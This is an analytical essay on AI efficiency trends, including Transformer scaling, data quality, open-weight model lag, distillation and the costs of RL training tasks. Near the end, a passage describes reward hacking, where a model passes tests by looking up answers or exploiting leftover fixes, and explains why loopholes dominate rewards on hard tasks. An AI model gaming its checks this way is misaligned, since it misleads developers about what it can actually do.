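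The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTMs, because researchers spent years working out how best to scale Transformers and have published very little on doing the same for LSTMs. Better settings could narrow the gap or even change the slope. The team notes that people thought for years that an older training procedure was much worse for Transformers, until others found settings that nearly closed the gap. Evidence from other studies is mixed. Bansal and colleagues found little difference in slope between Transformers and designs that were partly LSTMs, but Droppo and Elibol, who studied speech models, also found that Transformers improved faster with scale.

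The final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors. Ho, who had spoken to Gundlach, thought a shortage of compute had kept the experiments small and asked for someone to give the team more. The experiments also leave out post-training. They use the same text for every model, so they can't show what better data contributed.

### A fixed capability gets the discount once

The size of this effect is uncertain, but it changes how we should read the yearly estimates behind premise 1. At any given loss, a scale-dependent method saves the same amount of compute whatever the year. An LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute in 2017 to match a Transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP, and it would need the same multiple today. But since then developers have trained larger models and reached lower losses, where the Transformer's advantage is greater. If a statistical formula assumes one multiplier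 for all model sizes, this growing advantage will appear as software that improves every year.

Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which developers train the same Transformer design each year with more compute and no new ideas. Efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) estimates how much efficiency would have improved if compute had not grown. Using the earlier version of the paper, it compares the 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025 with only a 155-fold gain at a constant 10^18 FLOP. The time for the compute requirement to halve rises from about 7 months to about 13. Even this slower rate overstates the support for premise 2, because nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to the Transformer, so a developer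 that already had one would have gained much less from then on.

The paper may understate the effect. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of the network on each piece of text, give a constant twofold saving in compute. Forethought cites two studies that found larger savings, sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP in one and twentyfold at 10^20 FLOP in the other. The estimates differ widely, but in both studies the saving grows with compute.

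### Discovery on a small budget

Researchers might be able to use small models to discover improvements that help mainly in large ones. If they could do this reliably, a freeze on budgets would not stop them from finding new methods, but it would limit how much they gained from them.

In the University of Chicago study discussed earlier, Jack Sanderson, Henry Josephson and their colleagues at XLab reviewed advances in language models since about 2017 and divided them into two groups. Compute-independent advances help at both small and large scale, while compute-dependent ones help little, or even do harm, until a developer uses a lot of compute. The team then tested several methods on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three compute-independent methods together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. From the literature, the team estimated that compute-dependent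 advances reduced it by a factor of 10 to 50 or more. Josephson wrote for Epoch AI that compute-dependent advances, which consist almost entirely of the Transformer and its derivatives, account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative efficiency gain.

When Josephson reposted the Epoch AI article on LessWrong, a commenter disputed its claim that the biggest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop. The three largest advances in the study were the Transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention, a method that reduces memory use. Their inventors developed each with about 10^19 FLOP or less, roughly an hour's work for one modern AI chip and about ten million times less than a leading training run. The commenter also pointed out that the team had tested only one compute-dependent method, multi-query attention. It did not lower the loss, but it is meant to make finished models cheaper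 to run, and the team hadn't measured that.

These are good objections. The experiments show that some methods work at small scale, but the claim about the others comes from the team's reading of the literature. That claim also treats the compute needed to benefit from a method as the compute needed to discover it. According to the commenter, the important question is whether researchers can predict large-scale results from small experiments. Sometimes they can, as when OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from runs a thousand times smaller.

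Prediction is harder when researchers must choose among many candidates. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Developers then need larger trials to find out which ones still work at large scale. Josephson notes that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now occupy dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, far more than most independent researchers can use. So even if the final training run stayed the same size, the laboratory would need a lot of compute for experiments.

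Larger runs can also make discoveries easier. A careless first attempt might hide the advantage of a new method that is six times as efficient as a well-tuned old one, but if the new method is hundreds of times as efficient, even a bad implementation will outperform the old method. This may be partly why the Chinchilla correction took until 2022. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes suggests that Kaplan's mistake mattered little until training runs became huge, and that it took a series of expensive runs to expose it.

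The LessWrong commenter agreed that compute matters for research. They guessed that the same number of equally good researchers with a fifth of the compute would make algorithmic progress about half as fast. The estimate comes from a standard economic formula with assumed values, so it is only a rough guide.

### Better data as the rival explanation

The switch to the Transformer can't explain why compute needs have fallen so quickly in the last few years. Scher and Mertens and colleagues compared models that were overwhelmingly Transformers, so the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs cancels out. Ho makes a similar point about GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had risen tenfold a year, the newer model's software would be about a million times as efficient. Their designs differ, but he doesn't see how the differences could account for that large a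 gain.

He thinks most of the improvement came from data, and says the best argument for this comes from the AI researcher Beren Millidge. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Millidge compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's Qwen3. He describes their architecture and training setup as practically identical, but Qwen3 is vastly better. Llama 2 learned mostly from web pages that happened to include some mathematics and code. Qwen3 learned from large amounts of artificially generated mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which are much closer to the tasks people test models on. Nobody measures how well models handle obscure forum posts from 2008, where Millidge expects Llama 2 would do better.

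Millidge's other evidence is what developers pay for data. He put the annual revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that organize people to produce training data, at around $1 billion each, and believed most of it came from large AI laboratories. The laboratories were paying doctors, PhDs and other experts to write questions and worked answers, and buying copies of websites and software in which models could practice. Millidge admitted that his argument came from experience and was "theoretically just vibes". He proposed testing it by training old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see which change helps more.

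In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe reduced it 3.7-fold.

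Multiplying those figures would give a 44-fold gain, but the measured gain from changing both was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. As in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, multiplying the separate savings overstates the total. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. But effects that add up in benchmark points don't necessarily multiply when converted into compute.

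Some months earlier, Byrnes had guessed that nanochat's roughly 100-fold software gain over GPT-2 came from a factor of 8 for data, 5 for learning algorithms and 2.5 for better use of the hardware. His split agrees quite well with the experiment, though both concern very small models.

Byrnes's breakdown of what people call algorithmic progress helps show which gains might survive a freeze. For the core learning algorithm, he thinks improvements beyond the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction have added less than tenfold since 2018. A second group of inventions lets models handle much longer inputs, which he considers very important but can't quantify. A third fits the training process to particular hardware. This might speed up a rough first version 20-fold, but the gains are limited because no chip can be busy more than 100% of the time. The fourth group is data, including human expertise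 and text from stronger models. The last group includes reasoning at length and using tools, which give models new abilities and are hard to express as a saving in compute. Byrnes says he isn't an expert and wrote the essay quickly, but his categories show that no single rate describes everything called algorithmic progress.

### Would data gains continue on a frozen budget?

Data improvements seem to suit premise 2 better than the Transformer does, since a developer can change the text without training a larger model. However, their value may shrink with scale. A small model needs carefully chosen text because it has little capacity, while a large one can learn from far more text, even if much of it is poor. Patel and Han warn that heavy filtering can leave so little text that a large model has to train on it dozens of times, which works worse than using a larger, less selective collection.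 *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, claims that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

The 12-fold gain may also be hard to repeat. Most of the collections in the experiment were different selections from the same archive of web pages, and developers can only improve a fixed archive so much. Patel and Han did not test artificially generated data or new work by experts, which might allow further gains. They also think that model improvements contributed more than the 3.7-fold gain attributed to them, because many stopped large training runs from breaking down or running out of memory. An experiment with small models would not show this benefit, which developers get only by buying more compute.

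Some data gains, such as those from distillation, also depend on earlier spending. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model it learned from, with about 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute for the larger model, which had to be trained first. Ho isn't sure that such methods fully explain the rapid progress, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

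### Progress in 2025 with little growth in training compute

In February 2026, Ho observed that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If most progress had come from applying scale-dependent methods to larger training runs, progress should have slowed. He thinks better data is the more likely explanation, though the two explanations can overlap, since better data might also make models improve faster with scale.

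This is the best evidence for premise 2, and it shows that models can improve without training runs growing every year. But the total compute budgets of developers such as Anthropic kept growing. A laboratory can keep its training run the same size while using far more compute to test ideas and generate data, so this evidence doesn't show what would happen if the whole budget stopped growing.

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcing successful attempts, so a model has to succeed some of the time before the method can work. Ho thinks this training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. Forethought thinks the gains from reasoning training probably grow strongly with scale, but acknowledges that there is no conclusive evidence. If the gains do grow this way, some of the progress in 2025 came from a new way of using large models that developers had already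 paid for.

Progress through data also costs money. Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including the simulated settings where models practice tasks. Millidge thought data spending was plausibly growing about as fast as compute spending, at threefold to fourfold a year, though he said he didn't have enough data to claim this.

Premise 2 is therefore too strong. If budgets froze, the compute needed for a given capability would probably keep falling, because developers could still improve their data and find methods that work at any scale. But it would probably fall more slowly than it has so far, because developers would no longer get the growing benefit of scale-dependent methods, would have less compute to find new ones, and would still have to pay for better data.

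## Can developers with far less compute match the leaders?

If cost had stopped mattering, developers with small budgets would make the best model about as often as developers with large ones. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho asks whether poorer developers can compete at all. His examples include the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which together spent less than a tenth as much on compute in 2025 as Anthropic did. OpenAI spent even more than Anthropic.

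Most of the evidence concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Some developers of these models are wealthy, including Meta, which used to make the leading ones. Chinese companies with much less compute have since taken over that role. Both money and US export controls on chips limit how much compute they can get.

### Good results from small training runs

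The best-known case is R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Its figure for o1 is ten times higher, but that is a guess based on the assumption that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and spent comparatively little compute on additional training.

Ho warns that many claims about R1's low cost are exaggerated. The cost of a training run leaves out salaries, data and the compute used for experiments. Developers with small budgets still need experiments, and MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on them than on their final training runs. R1's figure also excludes whatever OpenAI spent finding out that reasoning models worked.

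Epoch AI's scores and compute estimates allow two closer comparisons. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, took about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP to train and scores 142.0 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. An updated R1, released three months later, scores 142.2 with an eighth of the compute. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026 by another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, scores 148.2 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scores 150.0 with about 11 times as much compute, though that estimate is speculative. The scores have margins of error of several points, so the two models in each pair are practically equal.

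But in both cases the leaders already had higher-scoring models. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.3 and was out by the time the updated R1 was released, and GPT-5.2, which scored 153.7, was out by the time of K2.5.

A developer can spend heavily and still fall behind. K2.5 scored slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI speculatively estimates used almost 90 times as much compute. Ho thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size. But in none of these cases did a developer take the lead while spending little.

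### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI came closer in July 2026 with its K3 model. *Kimi K3* (2026), the company's launch post, compares the model on eight coding benchmarks with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the strongest models on general release from Anthropic and OpenAI. K3 scored higher than Sol on six and higher than Fable on three. On DeepSWE, K3 scored 67.5, Sol 73.0 and Fable 70.0. On SWE Marathon, K3 scored 42, Sol 39 and Fable 35.

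Moonshot reported these figures itself, and one of the eight benchmarks is its own. The models also used different harnesses, the programs through which a model edits files and runs commands. K3's DeepSWE score changed little, to 67.3, when it used another harness. Moonshot acknowledges that K3 trails both rivals overall and that users will notice a gap.

The post has no benchmark devoted to written mathematics, but the blogger scaling01 (2026) reports early results from Epoch AI in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. K3 was not competitive on FrontierMath and scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. K3 therefore matched the leaders on some programming tests but was more than half a year behind them in difficult mathematics.

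Moonshot's post doesn't give K3's training compute, but a common rule of thumb gives a rough estimate: multiply the number of parameters the model uses per token (a word or piece of a word) by the number of tokens in its training text, then by six. The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) states that K3's predecessor uses 32 billion parameters per token and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. That gives 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's estimate. K3's own technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), states that it uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters per token. If K3 trained on the same amount of text, it would have taken about 10^25 FLOP, and with twice as much text, about 2 × 10^25. Even the higher figure is less than a third of Epoch AI's guess for GPT-5, which is nearly a year older than K3.

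Moonshot says that better design, data and training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, which came out a year earlier. Developers can compare their own methods directly, so this figure usefully supplements estimates of software progress from public data. It is near the low end of those estimates. By the rough estimate above, K3 benefited at least as much from additional compute as from better software.

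Moonshot, which people now cite as proof of what efficiency can do, deliberately scaled up because it had concluded that it needed to train with more compute. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, open-weight developers had made fast progress in post-training, but most had kept their models at around a trillion parameters. Moonshot argued that the gap to the best closed models would widen unless open developers scaled up pretraining as well.

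Later open-weight models still generally trail closed ones. *K2-Horizon*, a technical report from November 2026, describes a model that uses only 23 billion parameters at a time and, by its developers' account, ranks first or second among open-weight models on most coding and agentic benchmarks. The model scored higher than two versions of GPT-5.6 on a test of banking tasks, but OpenAI had already announced GPT-6 Astra by the time the report came out. Closed models also did substantially better on CritPt, a test of advanced scientific problem-solving. GLM-5.3, from Zhipu (now also known as Z.ai), led the open-weight models on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills in October. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models.

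### How long is the lag?

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the leading models overall from January to late May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three months in an earlier analysis covering 2023 to October 2025. This test is generous to open-weight models, because one counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in as few as 5% of simulated comparisons. If it must instead have the higher score, the lag is six months.

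Both figures probably understate the gap. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more to public ones, and that the leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also mentions that tests may overstate the gap when open models are run through outside hosting companies, because poor hosting can lower their scores.

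The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), a US government body, found a longer lag when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. It put the model about eight months behind the leaders, whereas the benchmarks DeepSeek chose suggested about two months. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results, and some of the tests were private.

The results for mathematics and programming differ sharply. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, V4 scored 96% or 97%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. These problems are now too easy to measure either model's ability well. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming benchmark, V4 scored 74% to GPT-5.5's 81%. But on PortBench, a private test in which models translate software tools from one programming language to another, V4 scored only 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%.

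Nathan Lambert (2026), who formerly built open models at the research institute Ai2, predicted in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that open-weight models would stay closest to the leaders in coding. He reasoned that public code is plentiful and that developers can automatically reward a model when its code works. K3's scores support his prediction, but results on PortBench suggest that some of the apparent closeness comes from tuning to familiar tests.

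The gap with the leaders also seems to depend on the difficulty of the task. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on narrow cyber tasks as a Claude model from four months earlier. scaling01 notes that on the institute's longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 only matched a Claude model from November, about seven months earlier.

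Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that followers are catching up faster. Writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, they split the history of language models into three eras and timed how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each. This took 8.5 months for reasoning models. In the current era of coding and other agents, it took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2. They say the time halved with each era, which fits the Opus figure better than the GPT one. Their measure also leaves out the leaders' progress after the first model of each era. In April 2026, Kimi K2.6 matched Opus 4.5 on the tests they used. Three days after K2.6's release, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scores almost 7 points higher than K2.6 on Epoch AI's index.

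All these lags are backward-looking. They measure how long ago the leaders reached a follower's current level. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leaders' current level. For K3, scaling01 estimated a backward-looking gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's index. The blogger then extended the trends for Moonshot and Zhipu to the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched in April. On those trends, both companies would reach that level in late December 2026, between eight and nine months after the launch. The forecast relies on an approximate score for Mythos Preview and assumes the trends continue.

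Epoch AI's data also suggest that the forward-looking gap could be longer. The open-weight models trailed by 8 points on average, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took eight and a half months to make that improvement. The forward-looking gap is more useful for estimating how long a smaller budget delays a developer, while the backward-looking gap shows how soon an existing capability becomes affordable.

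### Why software progress alone can't explain a four-month lag

Suppose that a follower's training run uses 1/G of the compute behind the leader's model. Both start with equally good software, which improves by a factor of r each year, and the follower gets no help from the leader. It will match the leader's model after

t = ln G / ln r

years. For a tenfold gap in compute, that comes to about 2.1 years if software improves threefold a year, and one year if it improves tenfold. To match the model in four months, software would have to improve by 10^3, or 1,000-fold, a year.

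The table gives the rate needed for other lags, and the saving the follower would need from some other source if software improved at the more plausible rates.

| Lag with a tenth of the compute | Yearly software progress needed without help | Other saving needed at threefold a year | Other saving needed at tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1,000-fold | 6.9-fold | 4.6-fold |
| 6 months | 100-fold | 5.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
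| 8 months | 32-fold | 4.8-fold | 2.2-fold |

The tenfold column probably understates the help that followers get, because some of the estimates behind that rate already include models that learned from stronger ones.

One possible explanation is that the gap in training compute is less than tenfold. Ho describes a gap in total compute, and Lambert points out that Chinese companies can use a larger share of theirs for training because they have had fewer customers to serve. Training budgets also grow while followers catch up. If every developer's training compute rises fourfold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's current compute has about a sixth of what the leader was using four months ago. But R1 and K2.5 do seem to have used eight to eleven times less compute than the models they matched, so followers must also be getting help.

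### Inventing, copying and distilling

Ho considers three ways a developer could make up for having less compute: inventing better methods faster than the leaders, copying their methods, or training on the outputs of their models (distillation). Only invention can put it ahead. The leader already has any method that is copied from it and can apply that method with ten times the compute, while distillation mainly passes on what the rival's model can already do. Copying and distillation might still help a developer overtake the leader later, by bringing it close enough for one good idea to put it ahead.

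A shortage of compute can encourage invention, because a developer has to look for savings and can take more risks when a failed run costs less. DeepSeek, for example, devised a more compact form of attention that other developers now use. But the leaders can run more experiments and gain more from improvements that depend on scale. They also pay better, with early-career researchers earning around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models based on the Transformer all came from OpenAI or Google. Ho accepts that these ideas may not have needed much compute, but still considers it significant that developers with plenty of compute came up with them.

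Developers clearly do copy leading systems. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a similar system in only seven months from a rough outline of the design. Ho estimates that the academic system used about half the compute and scored around 80% on a test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Several companies also produced reasoning models within months of o1's release.

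However, leaders can copy followers just as easily, especially followers that publish their models and methods. K3's design draws on several of DeepSeek's inventions and on academic work from late 2024, all of which OpenAI and Anthropic can also read about. Copying also takes time. Even if a follower learned every detail of a new model on the day of its release, a training run might take three months. That would use up most of a four-month lag, which suggests that followers start work before the release.

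Unlike copying, distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) mainly helps followers. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to pass on many of its R1 model's abilities to smaller models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

Ho admits that the evidence on how much compute distillation saves is poor. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only one part of the method, so the saving from it was probably smaller. OpenAI's mini models may have several times fewer parameters than the full versions, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. Neither figure converts directly into training compute. Ho tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the compute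 needed several-fold, but less than tenfold. That is roughly the amount left unexplained in the table. A lag of four to eight months is therefore consistent with followers having a tenth of the compute and making up much of the difference by learning from the leaders' models.

### How much mathematical skill carries over

DeepSeek also trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs, which shows how well distillation works for different skills. Here are their scores on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and the harder AIME competition, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

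| Model | Parameters used at a time | MATH | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 93.9% | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model uses about 25 times fewer parameters than R1. It keeps 86% of R1's score on MATH, but only 47% on GPQA and 36% on AIME. Ho estimates that, with distillation, a developer needs orders of magnitude less pretraining compute to reach a given score on MATH, but only several times less on GPQA.

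MATH contains many problems that even a weak model can solve, so the small model's score there doesn't show that mathematical ability is unusually cheap to copy. The small model does worst on AIME, which also tests mathematics. Even on MATH, it gets 16.1% of the problems wrong, about six times R1's 2.7%, so it has lost more ability on the harder problems than its overall score suggests. The Qwen models had also learned some mathematics before DeepSeek trained them further, so distillation accounts for only part of their performance.

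A developer that wants only to match an existing model on routine competition problems could therefore probably do so with a tenth of the compute. Harder problems need a larger model, and distillation helps little with problems that no existing model can solve. scaling01 pointed out in July that no Chinese model had produced a scientific breakthrough. The proofs of famous open problems announced this autumn came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

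Distillation may also become less useful. Lambert thinks it matters less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Ho notes that the leaders can also restrict access to their best models, which would keep followers from distilling them.

### Does Kimi K3 prove Ho wrong?

Ho concluded in April that efficiency probably can't make up for a tenfold gap in compute at the frontier, though he didn't rule it out. Lambert was more optimistic after K3 appeared three months later. In his newsletter, Interconnects, he cut his estimate of the lag from 6–9 months to 3–5 months. He wrote that Moonshot was competing with Anthropic and OpenAI with "far, far fewer resources", and that K3 should make most people think it more likely that China could take the lead outright.

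Lambert also thinks that distillation from American models contributed little to K3, but the only direct evidence he offers is the model's quality. The technical report gives his view some support because, according to genaiassembling, Moonshot trained nine teacher models of its own and distilled them into K3. This shows that Moonshot could do this stage without a rival's model, but not whether it had trained the teachers on text from one.

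K3 doesn't really test Ho's conclusion, because nobody outside the companies knows how much compute its rivals used. Moonshot had raised far less money than its rivals, but its training run may have been much more than a tenth the size of theirs. K3 is also a large model. scaling01 cites remarks by the chief executive of Cursor, a coding company, that imply some recent Claude and GPT models have around 1.5 trillion parameters, about half as many as K3, although the newest are probably larger.

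K3 also did not take the overall lead. To refute Ho, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' training compute would have to come first on a broad range of tests, including private ones, and stay competitive after the leaders' next release. Like Ho, Lambert says that catching up is cheaper than inventing the next paradigm and expects American companies to keep making the best models.

Successful followers could still slow the leaders down. Lambert argues that good open-weight models force closed developers to accept lower profit margins, which leaves them less to reinvest and makes it harder for them to raise money. This would weaken premise 5, that the money available grows faster than the remaining cost. The cheaper it becomes to copy a model, the less a leader can earn from developing it first. Lambert expects this competition to delay the most transformative AI, but not to stop OpenAI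 and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies.

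## Does automatic checking make programming and mathematics cheap to train?

Premise 3 depends on a training method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model learns by trial and error on tasks whose answers a program can check. OpenAI trained o1 this way on mathematics and coding problems. Automatic checking does not necessarily make the training cheap.

### How a model learns from checked answers

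Suppose the task is to write a function that merges overlapping appointments in a calendar, and someone has written tests for it. Training then goes like this:

1. The model writes several solutions, say 16. They differ because the model picks each word partly at random.
2. A program runs every solution against the tests and gives it 1 point if it passes them all and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average from each score. If 4 of the 16 solutions pass, the average is 0.25, so a pass counts as +0.75 and a failure as -0.25.
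4. The software adjusts the model's parameters to make the passing solutions more likely and the failing ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

The software then moves on to other tasks, and may return to this one when the model has improved.

For a Lean proof, the task is a theorem written in Lean and each attempt is a proof. An attempt earns 1 point if Lean accepts it and 0 if Lean reports an error. The other steps are the same. A wrong program can pass its tests, because they cover only the cases their author thought of. Lean checks every step of a proof, so an accepted proof establishes the theorem as stated unless there is a bug or the proof relies on an extra assumption. Much of the training in mathematics uses a simpler check than either, comparing the model's final answer with the known one.

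Automatic checking saves a lot of human marking. For *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 48,000 mathematics problems. At each of 200 steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 512 problems, or about 1.6 million attempts in all. Marking them by hand, at one minute each, would have taken about 27,000 hours.

The developer still has to pay for the attempts, though, and a failure costs as much to generate as a success. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* gives an example with attempts of half a million tokens, a length Mechanize expects models to reach soon. At $15 per million tokens, each attempt costs $7.50, and a group of 64 costs $480. Using the task five times across trial runs and final training costs $2,400. Mechanize has an interest in a high figure because its business is building training tasks,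 and it wants to show that cheap ones end up costing more than they save. A developer with its own chips may well pay less than $15 per million tokens.

### How many attempts does one lesson take?

If a model solves a task once in 1,000 attempts, the developer must generate 1,000 attempts, on average, to get one success. But the software learns by comparing attempts within a group, so it needs a group that contains both a success and a failure. If all the attempts fail, each score equals the average, and step 3 turns every score into zero. The same happens if they all pass. With success rate p and n attempts, the chance of getting a usable group is

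1 - (1 - p)^n - p^n

The table applies this to groups of 64, at Mechanize's $7.50 per attempt:

| Success rate | Chance that a group is usable | Attempts per usable group | Cost per usable group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 1,032 | $7,740 |
| 1 in 100 | 47% | 135 | $1,010 |
| 1 in 50 | 73% | 88 | $660 |
| 1 in 10 | 99.9% | 64 | $480 |

When the model succeeds half the time, the developer can use groups of 8 attempts instead of 64. A group of 8 costs $60 and has a more than 99% chance of containing both a success and a failure. Getting such a mix costs almost 130 times as much when the model succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts.

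Developers therefore choose tasks that a model solves sometimes but not too often. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and companies that build training tasks, and Epoch AI published the results in January 2026. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Once the rate reaches around 70%, a developer might drop the task for harder ones.

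Tasks that a model always fails can become useful for training later. One interviewee suggested a mix in which the model starts with success rates of 0% on some tasks, 5% on others and 30% on the rest. As it learns from the easier tasks, it starts to solve a few of the hardest. This only works if someone can supply tasks at every level between the model's current ability and the target. A developer that is catching up can start with a higher success rate by distilling a stronger model, but one working on problems that no model can solve has to create all the intermediate tasks itself.

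### What the tasks cost

Most of the people Barber and Denain asked about prices said a single task costs between $200 and $2,000. An especially complex software task might cost $20,000, though this is rare. Tasks also need an environment, the simulated setting the model works in. A copy of a website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a good replica of a complex product such as Slack. A developer that wants to keep rivals from buying the same tasks pays four to five times as much.

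Mathematics tasks are among the cheaper ones to make, because a problem with a known answer needs no simulated software. Decades of contests have also left a large supply of such problems. At $200 to $2,000 each, commissioning Cheng and colleagues' 48,000 problems would have cost between $9.6 million and $96 million. However, some interviewees thought demand for mathematics tasks was shrinking, partly because the skills carry over less well to other work. Demand was moving toward office work and more realistic programming, where tasks are harder to build.

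Reward hacking makes good tasks more expensive to create. A model reward hacks when it gets credit for a task without doing what the task's author intended. In a programming task, it might look up the solution online or find the fix in a later version of the code that someone forgot to remove. Interviewees consistently said that resistance to reward hacking was the most important quality of a task, and one said that it takes "many many iterations" to get there.

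Loopholes do the most damage on hard tasks. Suppose a model solves a task once in 1,000 attempts but passes the tests by cheating five times in 1,000. Five out of every six rewarded attempts are cheats, so training mostly teaches the model to cheat. If the model could solve the task half the time, the same loophole would account for only about 1% of the rewards. Tasks closer to the limit of what a model can do therefore need more carefully built checkers. By Mechanize's figures, a flawed $200 task could waste $2,400 of compute, and the developer might also have to undo what the model learned from it.

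Even so, tasks are a fairly small part of the total cost. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over a year. They put OpenAI's projected spending on research compute in 2026 at around $19 billion. Anthropic is the smaller company, but the difference is still large.

### Small models with small bills

The best evidence for premise 3 comes from Sina Weibo, a Chinese social media company. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Model, Big Logic*, describe VibeThinker-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that they trained for $7,800. They compare this with $294,000 for the equivalent stages of DeepSeek's R1, which has more than 400 times as many parameters. The table shows their results in mathematics (AIME and HMMT, another contest), programming (LiveCodeBench) and science (GPQA):

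| Benchmark | Starting model | VibeThinker-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 4.3 | 74.4 | 70.0 |
| HMMT 2025 | 0.6 | 50.4 | 41.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 0.0 | 55.9 | 65.9 |
| GPQA | 16.4 | 46.7 | 71.5 |

VibeThinker beat R1 at contest mathematics but scored 10 points lower in programming and 25 points lower in science. Xu and colleagues blame the programming gap mainly on their starting model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had been trained mostly on mathematical text.

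The reported total training cost of $7,800 covers only the post-training, which took 3,900 hours on Nvidia H800 chips at $2 an hour. Alibaba had already paid for the pretraining. The figure also leaves out salaries and, presumably, failed trial runs. R1's $294,000 excludes pretraining too, so the comparison is fair, but neither figure is the cost of creating such a model from scratch.

Test questions in the training data might also have raised the scores. Xu and colleagues argue against this by noting that Alibaba released the starting model in September 2024, before the 2025 contests. That rules out the questions having been in the starting model's training data, but their own post-training came later. They removed any training example that shared ten consecutive words with a test question, which would catch copies but could miss reworded versions.

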